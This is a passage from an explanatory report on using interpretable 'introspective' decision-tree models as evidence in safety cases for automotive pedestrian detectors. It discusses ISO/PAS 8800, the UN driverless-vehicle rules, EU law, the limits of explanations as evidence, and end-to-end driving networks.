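The most relevant guidance for the automotive industry is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project. It contains few detailed requirements for the finished product because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly.

Several of its requirements, as Hawkins summarises them, fit what an introspective model produces. Developers must record known weaknesses and the part of the input space each one affects. If a network meets its safety requirements in only part of that space, they must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. They must also choose tests by suitable methods, such as equivalence classes and boundary values. The leaves of a decision tree can suggest the classes, and its cut-offs can suggest the boundaries.

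Hawkins used a different method to examine fog. He describes tests that gradually add artificial haze to images until the network no longer meets its target, a mean average precision of 0.90. The chosen network met this target up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. Engineers could use such a result to set a fog limit for the car. An introspective model would be more useful for finding conditions that are harmless on their own but cause trouble together, such as light fog and a partly hidden sign.

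ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how many errors are tolerable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk of the whole car into error rates for the AI component. According to the framework, no one has done this for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver takes over on request. Nolte and colleagues similarly object that developers must trace requirements from the vehicle down to the AI component without being given a method. An introspective model can estimate that the detector misses 30% of a group of pedestrians, but it cannot determine whether 30% is acceptable.

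The specification may also apply to the introspective model. Nolte and colleagues quote its definition of an AI model as one that makes predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". A decision tree fitted to data meets this definition, even if it is easy to read. The specification covers AI used as a safety mechanism, so a tree that supervises the detector in the car would need its own safety requirements. The specification is less helpful if engineers use the tree only during development, because it excludes specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods.

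As of October 2026, ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. On 7 October, it registered the first part of a new ISO 8800 series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, as a project. Work on two technical reports began in June 2026. One, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, could be relevant to introspective models, and the other is about applying ISO/PAS 8800 to particular cases.

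ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, replaced ISO/TR 4804, the source of Kurzidem and colleagues' term "equivalence class", in April 2025. It gives guidance on design, testing and post-deployment monitoring for level 3 and level 4 systems, and an annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO has marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision too.

### UN and EU rules

UN rules now make the safety case part of the approval of driverless cars. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system drives at least as well as a competent human, have an audited safety management system, and monitor their cars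 in use. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption.

According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the new UN regulation is number 185, and Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This leaves manufacturers room to include an introspective model in their evidence, but an authority need not find it convincing. Manufacturers who fit the model to simulated scenes can expect questions about the simulator, because the rules also set credibility criteria for virtual tests.

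A further document is meant to clarify what evidence manufacturers should provide. A draft of it, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), was due for discussion in September 2026.

In EU vehicle approval, UN regulations serve either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025). The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts vehicles covered by EU type approval from most of its direct requirements for high-risk AI. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements, which include transparency and accuracy, into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in vehicles. A manufacturer would therefore present an introspective model mainly under vehicle law.

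### How experts rate explanations as evidence

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* is based on interviews with 15 experts in AI, explainable AI (XAI) and certification. It concludes that explanations help developers because they can reveal a network's biases and failures. The expected effect on certification is limited, because certification relies on comprehensive and correct information about a system.

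These are opinions about explanation methods in general. Introspective models have an advantage because anyone with labelled images can test their predictions. But they are not comprehensive either, since they leave out every condition that has no column in their data.

Jia and colleagues similarly conclude from their medical example that explanations are valuable for a safety case but not sufficient. They say their own evidence would not justify using the network on patients. Justifying that would often take clinical trials. For a pedestrian detector, the closest equivalent is testing the detector, and then the whole car, in the conditions where it will drive.

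### Does a readable model create unearned confidence?

A tree with plausible rules may persuade reviewers that the team understands the detector, even if the rules account for only some of its errors. It sounds plausible that a detector misses more pedestrians in fog, so a reviewer may not ask whether that rule comes from 1,000 scenes or from one foggy street. Experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues support this concern, since people who could see a model's calculation were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

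A model can give the highest ranks to the factors experts expect and still predict badly. Jia and colleagues used doctors' judgement to check their ranking, but they note that a clinically valid ranking does not by itself establish trust.

A safety team can print the evidence beside each rule: the number of independent scenes, the miss rate on unseen data, and the uncertainty of that rate. The team should also state what share of all misses falls outside the rules. In the invented tree, 50 of the 200 misses are in the leaf that looks safe.

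The team can also check whether the safety case's main claim would still have enough support without the introspective model. If independent tests of the detector are sufficient, a misleading tree can do only limited harm. Otherwise, the team was relying on the tree as proof and has to defend its accuracy in much more detail. An average such as "95% of frames" can also create unjustified confidence, so leaving out explanations altogether would not solve the problem.

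### What if the network steers the car directly?

An introspective model of a detector can be used only if the driving system has a detector. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) contrasts cars that have separate modules for perception and planning with end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into control commands. An end-to-end network may never output a box around a pedestrian, in which case engineers cannot count missed boxes.

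They can model the car's behaviour instead. One possible target variable is the braking margin

$$m = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *d* is the distance to the pedestrian when the car starts to brake, *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. At 50 km/h and 8 m/s², the car needs about 12 m to stop. If it starts to brake 20 m away, the margin is 8 m. If it starts 10 m away, the margin is −2 m and it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. If it never brakes, *d* is 0 and the margin is −12 m. The table therefore includes the worst failures, which have no value when the target is box shift. (If the car can also swerve, the smallest gap between car and pedestrian is a better target.)

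This target is closer to actual harm than a missed box is, but it is harder to measure. Engineers need a simulator or a test track, because someone or something else controlled the car in a recorded drive. If the network under test would have steered differently, the images after that point don't show what its camera would have recorded. Engineers also can't tell from a negative margin whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them but braked too late.

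Some designs avoid part of the problem. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe networks that keep several modules, which are trained together with planning as the main goal. If one of those modules still outputs detected objects, engineers can model its misses as before, although some misses may not affect the planned path.

Atakishiyev and colleagues' overview of explanation methods lists no study that translates a whole end-to-end driving network into a more interpretable model. An introspective model has the easier task of predicting failures. Kuhn did something similar by predicting when an automated car would hand control back to its driver, but used a neural network whose named inputs describe the car rather than road conditions such as rain. Regulators are also taking up end-to-end systems and safety-case provisions, both of which are on a UN working group's agenda for December 2026,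 according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Use by manufacturers and authorities

None of the studies discussed here reports that a manufacturer has used an introspective model in the safety case for a production car, or that an approval authority has accepted one. The nearest example is IAV's use of the uncertainty wrapper on an existing AI component. The safety cases by Hawkins and by Nolte and colleagues are worked examples. Nolte's colleagues include employees of Mercedes-Benz and MAN, but the group states that its safety case does not describe any of the companies' products.
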